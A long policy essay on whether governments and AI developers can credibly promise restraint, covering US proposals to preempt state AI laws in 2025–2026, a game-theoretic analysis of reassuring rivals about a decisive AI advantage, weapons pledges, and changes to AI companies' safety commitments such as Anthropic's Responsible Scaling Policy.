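The same year, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) made a similar promise to one another, agreeing not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded films and software. They have never agreed on exactly what counts as an electronic transmission. India and South Africa have objected that poorer countries lose revenue as goods that used to cross borders on discs arrive as files. Supporters reply that the sums are small and that duties would raise costs for local businesses.

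The WTO works by consensus, so any member can block a renewal. When the 1999 Seattle conference collapsed, it was unclear whether the promise still held, but governments generally continued to charge no duties until ministers renewed it in 2001. In Abu Dhabi in 2024, ministers agreed that the promise would expire at their next conference or on March 31, 2026, whichever came first.

These three cases suggest that the end date Thierer and Frazier rely on is weaker protection than it looks. Each ban was temporary at first but lasted for decades. The companies that benefited from the two American bans cared a lot about renewal and knew when the vote was coming, while future passengers had no lobby. Congress could have ended either ban by doing nothing, whereas it would have had to repeal a permanent law. But if a ban is meant to end once officials have learned enough, the law has to specify what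 they need to learn and who decides whether they have.

### The bare ban on state AI laws

The first serious attempt to suspend state AI laws came in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. The clause spared general laws, such as those against fraud, but it would have replaced the suspended laws "with essentially nothing" at the federal level (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

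Senators tried to soften the clause. One version tied it to federal broadband money, and a late compromise would have shortened the ban to five years. The compromise collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate struck the clause by 99 votes to 1. By then, state legislatures were already working on AI laws. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing Democrats in Congress, counted AI bills in all 50 states that year and about 100 measures enacted in 38 of them.

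In November the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. MacKenzie, in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, complained that nobody had published the text or said how long the ban would last. The Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push* reported that many lawmakers didn't want to suspend state laws without a national framework because they feared a surge in deepfakes and AI scams. On December 2 Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) called this the White House's second major defeat on the issue that year. President Trump signed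 his executive order against state AI laws the following week.

### The offer of June 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 changed the debate, according to Bullock. The model could find software flaws on a huge scale. Obernolte had supported the 2025 clause and had spent months looking for a Democrat who would back preemption. Trahan agreed to work with him and cited Mythos as a reason. In June they published a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

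The draft would have suspended for three years state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. In return, frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and let licensed outside organizations assess their precautions. It would also have set aside $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal testing body, and given it the power to write detailed rules for those organizations.

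Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, thought the draft's safety provisions were the best federal ones proposed so far. Illinois already required audits, but the developer would choose and pay its auditor, and no state official had clear authority to set standards for the work. Auditors would therefore compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency that licensed them could prevent this. Bullock still thought the draft would do more harm than good, because of what it took away from the states.

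The problem was the draft's definition of "development", which included training, setting the goals of training and deciding whether a model was safe to release. A state might try to avoid the ban by writing its law about something else, but the Supreme Court has been strict about such attempts. In 2012 it struck down California's ban on selling meat from animals that slaughterhouses had treated inhumanely, because the law worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may regulate. Bullock expected courts to read the AI draft the same way. A state law on chatbots for children might be void if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Texas's ban on developing AI to make child sexual abuse material would almost certainly have been void.

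Bullock worried even more about laws the states hadn't written yet. If AI became much more dangerous in 2027 or 2028, states would probably respond faster than Congress, but the draft would have stopped them. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the proposal disastrous on similar grounds, since it left oversight largely to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to provide it.

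Bullock suggested a simpler trade in which a federal law on audits or incident reports would displace only state laws on the same subject, and the states would keep everything else.

### The bill of July 2026

The sponsors moved a long way toward this on July 23, when they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Lori Trahan's office said in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* that the sponsors had spent seven weeks rewriting the draft in response to criticism. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft because its ban was too broad, now supported the bill.

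*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Lori Trahan's office published, would forbid states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and reports of safety incidents. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws to developers.

The federal duties depend on a developer's size. A company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and taken in more than $50 million, would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor to check its compliance every year. Developers with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also need a licensed organization to judge, at least every six months, whether their precautions were good enough. Developers of frontier models would have 72 hours to report a serious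 incident, such as the theft of a model's weights.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one would last 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only after finding that the danger still existed. A company that defied an order could owe up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison.

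The bill would leave some frontier developers only partly regulated. A company that trains a frontier model but has spent only $800 million on AI over three years would have to report serious incidents but wouldn't need a safety framework or an auditor, and no state could newly impose either duty. For this company, the bill comes close to the bare ban of 2025. The agency could raise the spending thresholds but not lower them, so if cheaper models turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law. Winter and Bullock wanted agencies to set such definitions in order to avoid that delay.

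The FRONTIER Act would also limit the federal government's own power to restrict models. In June the Commerce Department had used its export control powers to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Under the bill, emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

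This promise would be binding in the strongest of the three senses, because the law would treat a breach as void. The government would keep the power to act and give up only the freedom to improvise, which avoids the usual danger of such promises. But officials could argue that the limit didn't apply by giving a different reason for a restriction, such as trade policy. A later Congress could also authorize other restrictions by a statute that expressly referred to this section, much as a later law can override the National Emergencies Act.

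The three-year limit had meanwhile disappeared, and the section that displaces state law sets no end date. This makes sense if federal duties are replacing state ones, because ending preemption after three years would leave developers with both. But it means the bill no longer creates a learning period, only ordinary preemption.

### The Senate draft and the position in December 2026

The Senate's negotiators went further on federal power. As Stan describes it, the duty of care in their draft would require developers of the most capable models to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. If the government blocked a model as unsafe, the company could challenge the decision in court. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, negotiated with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune. They disagreed about who should run the safety tests and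 had not published any text by mid-September.

By the end of that month the talks had stopped. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz was frustrated by the lack of a deal and that the committee would not act before the November elections. Any vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress. Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026), but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little agreement among them and a president who still opposed regulation.

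On November 19 Trahan proposed another change to the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would now override state laws with weaker protections than its own and leave stronger state laws in place. The table shows how much the offers had changed.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | For how long | Federal duties or powers in return | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
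| Budget clause, 2025 | Most laws aimed at AI | Ten years | None | Struck by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | No text published | Not stated | None announced | Left out of the bill |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development | Three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside assessments, money for CAISI | Its frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act |
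| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas | No end date | Similar duties, plus emergency orders against a model | Introduced, not passed |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws; exact scope unpublished | Not published | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models | Talks stalled in September |
| Trahan's rewrite, November 2026 | Laws weaker than the federal ones | Not stated | Federal duties as a minimum | Proposed |

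None of these proposals had become law by early December, and the states remained free to regulate AI. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

### What the bargaining says about a simple ban

Thierer favored a temporary ban partly because it seemed politically easier than a national policy. The record since 2025 counts against this. A ban on its own lost 99 to 1, a second attempt failed before any text was published, and the proposals that won any Democratic support all included federal duties. Legislators evidently see a ban on rules as a concession to the industry rather than a neutral step, and they want something in return.

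A lopsided vote doesn't prove that the ban was bad policy. Some senators may have disliked putting it in a budget bill, and the later offers came after Mythos had frightened people who were previously relaxed. Supporters of a ban can also rightly point out that the more elaborate bargains haven't passed either, so developers still face the patchwork of state laws that first worried them.

But their own argument for a learning period favors the later offers, because the spaceflight ban shows that officials may learn little when nobody has to report to them. The 2025 clause would have repeated that mistake on a larger scale, since it required no information from developers. It would also have removed the states' power to protect bystanders, whereas the spaceflight law let the FAA keep its power to do so. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would receive incident reports within days and assessments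 of the largest developers every six months. If Congress wanted to wait three years before writing stricter rules, it would at least have some evidence by then.

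## Whether states can make restraint credible to rivals

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, a developer could go to court to hold the government to the act's limits, but China could not do the same if the United States broke a promise to it. A state's promise can still be legally binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly announcing an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests. But the court could not force France to comply, and the announcement didn't cover underground tests, which France continued until 1996.

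Patell and Guest consider a promise that would be much harder to believe, that the United States would leave a rival alone even once it could easily destroy that rival. They suppose that the United States might build AI that outperforms people at almost all intellectual work, well before any other country does. This might give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way against any rival indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible, partly because the United States would also have to protect itself from nuclear retaliation. But a rival that feared for its survival might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. The United States could make such an attack less likely by convincing the rival that it would keep its promise.

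### What a broken promise has to cost

The paper's appendix models this as a game. The American government is either restrained, meaning it would gain nothing from subjugating its rival, or aggressive, and the rival doesn't know which. The United States promises restraint and attaches a penalty *m* to breaking that promise. The rival then decides whether to attack, which would hurt both sides. If the rival doesn't attack, the United States obtains its advantage and chooses whether to use it.

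Let *V*<sub>D</sub> be what an aggressive government would gain by using the advantage against its rival. It keeps the promise only if

*V*<sub>D</sub> ≤ *m*.

The publishing game had the same condition. If *V*<sub>D</sub> is 100 and the penalty for a breach is 40, an aggressive government gains 60 by breaking its word. If the penalty is 120, it loses 20, so it does better by holding back and getting 0.

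An aggressive government would make this promise as readily as a restrained one, since neither wants to be attacked. The rival therefore cannot infer American intentions from the promise. The promise can reassure the rival only by ensuring that the United States would not gain from breaking it, whatever its intentions.

Leaders can tie their own hands, as Schelling's house buyer did with a bet. A president could publicly vow, for example, to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, and would lose face at home and abroad for breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit.

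A sunk cost is one that a state pays upfront, whatever it does later. A state that mobilizes its troops in a crisis spends money that a bluffer might prefer to save, so the expense is some evidence that it is willing to fight. Sunk costs don't work as evidence of restraint, because an aggressive government gains even more than a restrained one from not being attacked early. It would pay just as willingly and wait for its chance.

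Like sunk costs, installment costs fall on the state whatever it does, but they come later. For example, a country that builds a nuclear base on an ally's territory has to keep paying to maintain the base. Installment costs fail to show restraint for the same reason sunk costs do.

Reducible costs are those a state pays upfront but can partly recover by acting as it said it would. Bomb shelters are expensive, but they reduce a country's losses if it goes to war, so building them makes a threat to fight more believable. To show restraint, the United States would need to pay a cost that it could recover by staying peaceful. It could place many AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

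The table shows what an aggressive government would get under each arrangement if using its advantage were worth 100 and the cost were 120.

| Kind of signal | Government uses its advantage | Government holds back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | −20 | 0 | Hold back |
| Sunk costs | −20 | −120 | Use the advantage |
| Installment costs | −20 | −120 | Use the advantage |
| Reducible costs | −20 | 0 | Hold back |

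An advantage of placing chips abroad is that the penalty doesn't depend on anyone being outraged. But the United States might try to take the chips back by force. It would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its rival, before the host could destroy them. If the chips were due back on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then to attack.

### Making a breach impossible

A foreclosure guarantee would remove the option of breaking the promise, so no penalty would be needed. For instance, the United States might build only AI systems that can't design devastating new weapons, or that refuse to do so no matter who asks.

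Nobody knows how to reliably limit what AI systems do, and users often get them to do things that the developers tried to prevent. A rival would also have to check that the known systems had the promised limits and that no secret systems existed, which might mean tracking much of the computing power in the United States. Even a limited system might help scientists invent a sensor that finds nuclear submarines, which the military could then use to plan an attack without AI. The system might also help build a successor without the limits.

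The guarantee could instead apply to weapons, such as an "active shield" that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. The owner would have reason to fake an attack, and the enemy would have reason to hide one. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler, because it only has to detect its own location. But the United States would have to convert most of its arsenal, since a rival would worry about the unconverted weapons.

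Patell and Guest also discuss automatic punishment, such as a switch that cuts the power to important military data centers if the United States strikes first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar procedure, under which a party's complaint of a serious breach would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force. A mechanical switch would leave less room for argument, but a rival might trigger it with false evidence and then attack while the United States was unable to defend itself.

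### Power shift and type shift

Two obstacles make restraint harder to promise credibly for powerful AI than for most other matters between states. One is the power shift problem, which is that AI could change both what a state gains by breaking its promise and what it loses. Suppose that breaking the promise would gain the United States 100 today and lose it 120 in trade and alliances. If AI later made the country so strong that the gain rose to 1,000, it would break the promise. The loss might also fall to 60, because the United States would need its partners less. Patell and Guest don't expect the loss to reach zero, since leaders might prefer a prosperous, admired country to one that rules by force. They suggest, speculatively, that the United States could put up historical treasures as security, because AI wouldn't make those more plentiful.

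The type shift problem is that the people in charge may change, or may want different things once they have more power. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, *c* the cost of war to the rival, and *V*<sub>B</sub> what the rival would lose if the United States subjugated it. The rival holds off only if

*p* ≤ *c* / *V*<sub>B</sub>.

If the rival would lose 30 from war and 300 from subjugation, it attacks when it puts the chance of a change that leads to its subjugation above 10%. That is a low limit to stay under for a country that can elect a new president every four years.

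A penalty larger than anything an aggressive government could gain would also restrain an aggressive successor, so the rival wouldn't need to care who won the next election. The 10% limit matters when the penalty is smaller than that, which the power shift makes likely.

### What the United States could do without new technology

Several of the measures in *Demonstrating Restraint* need only a decision by officials or Congress. The most obvious is regular talks with rivals, between governments and between outside experts. Private promises are easy to make, so they prove little. But frequent meetings would give rivals fresh evidence about whoever was in office, and would show American officials whether rivals believed them.

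The government could also have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how their AI should behave. It could limit who may use versions of the models without this principle, audit their use and require a public procedure for changing the specifications. Private developers' models would matter too, because rivals may not distinguish between American companies and the American state. When DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, built a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of US power.

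A president could appoint military leaders with a record of using force sparingly. The defense secretary can currently restrict information about some of the Pentagon's most secret weapons programs to a handful of people in Congress. The Pentagon could rule this out for weapons developed with AI.

Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, meaning an attack designed to leave the victim unable to retaliate. The requirement would have to be worded to cover attacks by AI systems, which might involve no soldiers and last only hours. The definition of a significant armed conflict in a 2014 war powers bill might not cover such attacks, because it partly describes a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. Congress could also close the exceptions that let a president indefinitely keep most of its members uninformed about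 a covert operation.

Patell and Guest think that each of these measures is probably too weak alone but that several together might be enough. A later president or Congress could change the rules they all rest on, so the measures would mostly slow an aggressive government down and make its intentions more visible. They could also backfire, since rivals might take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that such weapons were close. Rivals may also demand more promises from a state known to be good at binding itself. A state's past conduct also affects its credibility. In February 2026, the month the paper appeared, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which probably hurt any American reputation for restraint.

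Limits built into AI chips would be a stronger measure, but the technology could take several years to develop.

### When the promise doesn't have to be perfect

Patell and Guest conclude that it would be difficult to make a believable promise of restraint to a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, though it might be possible with a great deal of policy work and some technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about an uncertain rival, which they consider the realistic case. Such a rival needs only enough reassurance to make an immediate attack look like the worse choice. If it also expects to catch up eventually, the promise has to last only until it does.

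Uncertainty can make a large difference. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that the United States would get it. The rival then sees a 25% chance of facing a dominant United States. Given the losses assumed above, it would attack if it thought the overall chance of subjugation was more than 10%. American promises would therefore only have to persuade it that a dominant United States would be at most 40% likely to subjugate it.

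This leeway would probably shrink as AI improved. If the rival became 80% sure that the United States was about to dominate it, the promises would have to cut the 40% to 12.5%. So restraint is easiest to demonstrate while the danger still seems remote, when governments have the least reason to make sacrifices for it.

### Giving up biological weapons

States have sometimes renounced weapons without waiting for a treaty. By the late 1960s, both the United States and the Soviet Union had advanced biological weapons. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes an American complex that included a research laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air testing site in Utah. After a six-month review, the National Security Council concluded that these weapons gave the country no compelling military advantage. On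 November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defense.

The United States largely kept its word and had destroyed its biological weapons stocks by 1973, but no international inspectors verified this. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had held on to about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of the president's orders.

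Other countries seemed to follow. Canada, Sweden and Britain declared that they had no biological weapons and didn't intend to make any. The Soviet Union at first wanted a treaty that also covered chemical weapons, but dropped that demand in March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

The Soviet Union secretly expanded its program. The treaty provided for no inspections, and a country that suspected cheating could do little more than complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted to the program only in 1992. Ken Alibek, who had helped to run it, later said that he and his colleagues had thought Nixon's announcement was a trick.

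The inequality explains both countries' behavior if it allows for secrecy. When a breach is discovered only with probability *q*, the expected penalty for breaking the promise is *q* × *m*. If cheating gains a state 100 and the chance of discovery is one in ten, the penalty has to be at least 1,000 to deter it. The United States already had nuclear weapons and saw little use for biological ones, so even a small penalty was enough to keep it from cheating. Soviet leaders evidently thought the weapons were worth having and had good reason to expect that nobody would prove a breach.

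A country could hardly hide using AI to subjugate another, but it might well hide a model that lacked the limits it had promised. Foreclosure guarantees without inspections would therefore encourage the same kind of cheating. AI is easier to monitor than germs in one way, because the largest data centers are enormous and use a great deal of power, but outsiders can't tell from a building's size what the models inside it can do.

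### The pledge not to blow up satellites

Breaking a promise not to shoot down satellites is much harder to conceal. In April 2022 the United States pledged to stop destructive tests of missiles fired from Earth at satellites. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) reports that the State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties". When Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in 2021, the US military counted more than 1,500 pieces of debris that day, and seven people on the International Space Station had to shelter in their capsules.

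By October 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023). Most of them had no tests to give up. The Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022) lists only four countries that have ever run one: the United States, Russia (including the Soviet Union), China and India. Russia, China and India do not appear to have joined. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on every state to refrain from such tests. China and Russia voted against the resolution, and India abstained. The resolution isn't legally binding, as Foye and Rosa Hernández note in *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban* (2022).

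No country seems to have destroyed a satellite in this way since 2021. That is weak evidence that the pledge has restrained anyone, because there were also no such tests between 2008 and 2019, before any country had made the pledge.

The United States also gave up very little by making the pledge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) explains that missile defenses use almost the same technology as anti-satellite missiles, and that a satellite can be the easier target because its path is predictable. A country can therefore keep the ability to shoot down satellites by practicing against missiles. Because the United States would gain so little by breaking the pledge, the risk of some embarrassment may be enough to deter it.

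Congress has never written the 2022 pledge into law, and any administration could drop it, as the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* points out. Congress did bind a president in 1985, when it barred tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow refrained from them. That condition gave Moscow a reason to keep refraining, which the 2022 pledge doesn't do because it applies whatever Russia and China do.

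The competition has moved to weapons the pledge doesn't cover. In September 2026 the United States acknowledged for the first time that it has weapons in orbit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). The following month China fired an interceptor from a satellite. The American commander in the Pacific said China had tried to mask the test with a ground launch, as Altman (2026) reported in *New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor Test*. The test left no dangerous debris, according to sources cited by Trevithick and Altman (2026) in *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*.

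The pledge is easy to verify because it covers one kind of test with one visible result, but that narrowness also makes it easy to work around. A promise not to use AI to design a particular weapon would have the same weakness, since AI that can design that weapon could probably design others that nobody had thought to ban.

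## Whether AI developers keep promises of restraint

Unlike the satellite pledge, the promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023 were broad and vague, and researchers had to make 480 separate judgments to assess whether the companies had kept them.

### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies made eight promises, including to test models for dangers such as help with weapons, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights. They did not promise to stop building or releasing anything.

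Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each question where they found enough evidence that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores.

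Companies scored lowest on their promise to protect model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, so the other five must have averaged just over 50%. This promise matters more than most because anyone who steals the weights isn't bound by the developer's other promises.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its word, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing information, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Wang and colleagues also ignored leaks and press reports, so a company could raise its score by writing more about itself. Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff for evidence, and some of the other signatories hardly develop models. The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed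 anything, because many of these companies might have tested their models anyway.

Wang and colleagues point out that the White House set up no way to monitor the promises. They recommend that companies report publicly on what they have done, for example six months after signing. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI and judged that voluntary commitments by developers had the weakest design. Rost included them because in practice they govern the most capable systems.

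In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary accord. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord created no legally binding rules. But the audits could supply some of the evidence that was missing in 2023, if the public gets to see the results.

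### Anthropic's promise to pause

Keeping a promise to stop training can cost a developer far more than keeping a promise to test. Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop in September 2023, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. It wrote that its system of safety levels required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards did not keep up with its models (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

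Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out what the company would do if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Anthropic would have to protect the model against persistent misuse, and its weights against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. If it couldn't do this at once, it could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

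In a footnote, the policy already reserved Anthropic's right to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without similar protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's board could also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body set up to keep the company to its mission. It did so in May 2025, the same month the company first applied the stricter safeguards to a model. The security standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. The new version excluded every insider who had or could request access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic said that so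 few employees could steal a model that they didn't significantly affect the risk. That may be true, but a company that can redefine a standard just as it takes effect isn't giving up much freedom.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the promise to pause.

| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must hold back | Whenever its own safeguards fall short | When it has a clear lead, or when all its close competitors have strong safeguards and it doesn't |
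| What it must do if a model remains risky | Withdraw the model or delete its weights if quicker measures fail; pause training of equally capable models | Publish an assessment of the risk and explain whether the benefits justify it |
| If rivals are careless | It may lower its safeguards, but must say so and lobby for regulation | It may go ahead; if this argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must both approve |
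| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the trust | The same |

The new policy still lists the safeguards that Anthropic thinks the whole industry needs, but the company wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

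Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, so crossing one did little to persuade governments or other companies to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And no company could meet the highest standards alone. A RAND Corporation report found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

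The point about tests is fair, although Anthropic had previously dealt with the problem by applying the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure. The argument about competition is weaker, because Anthropic also had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. It hoped then that governments would have stepped in by the time the promise became hard to keep. When they didn't, keeping the promise looked like a mistake to the people who had made it, which is the pattern Kydland and Prescott described for governments.

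Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Strictly speaking, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, because it followed its own procedure for changes and published the new text before a pause had come due. But anyone who was counting on a pause still lost it.

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times since. In the July 2026 version, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the two duties to delay don't cover, but this wording doesn't oblige it to pause.

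In November Anthropic told investors in its amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the policy's threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models. The 2025 policy had a similar threshold and required any model that reached it to have at least enough security to stop theft by states. When a model reaches the threshold in the current policy, Anthropic must delay only if one of the two conditions about competitors is true.

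### The critics and Anthropic's answer

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, and says the company "has quietly weakened its safety pledges". The center specifically objected that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. By November 24, more than 1,000 people had signed, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

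Anthropic announced the February change and explained it at length, so the word "quietly" is unfair, but the complaint about the change's substance is accurate. The number of signatures shows how widely people distrust the company, but it isn't evidence that a pause by Anthropic alone would have made anyone safer.

After the statement appeared, a spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that Anthropic had tried to start "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to that vision. This didn't address the pause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had addressed it more directly in an October reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility and listed decisions that had cost the company money. Anthropic had delayed the release of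 Mythos, blocked many biological questions and refused to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had left Anthropic no real choice.

The list is decent evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back to its own disadvantage. It is weaker evidence that developers keep promises, because Anthropic made most of these decisions as it went along. A rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know in advance what Anthropic will do.

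### Promises that depend on rivals

Other developers had written similar exceptions before Anthropic dropped its pause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

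Google DeepMind kept more discretion in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It described the framework's safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It didn't set out any steps it would have to take before departing from them.

Each exception is reasonable on its own, since a safeguard does little good if the public can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Together, the exceptions let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. Suppose a new company releases a dangerous model with three of ten recommended safeguards. OpenAI could then argue for keeping four, and Google DeepMind could cite both companies to justify weakening its own safeguards, without any of the three breaking a promise.

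Anthropic's two remaining duties to delay apply only when the company is clearly ahead or when its competitors are all careful. Neither applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is the case people worry about most. Both also require clear or strong evidence about what competitors are doing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack this evidence, and without it the company has no duty to wait.

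Some developers have offered to hold back if others do. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

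In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably. Karpf thought it unwise to let the industry police itself, and pointed out that the call came from the company winning the race, which a general slowdown would suit better than it would suit its competitors.

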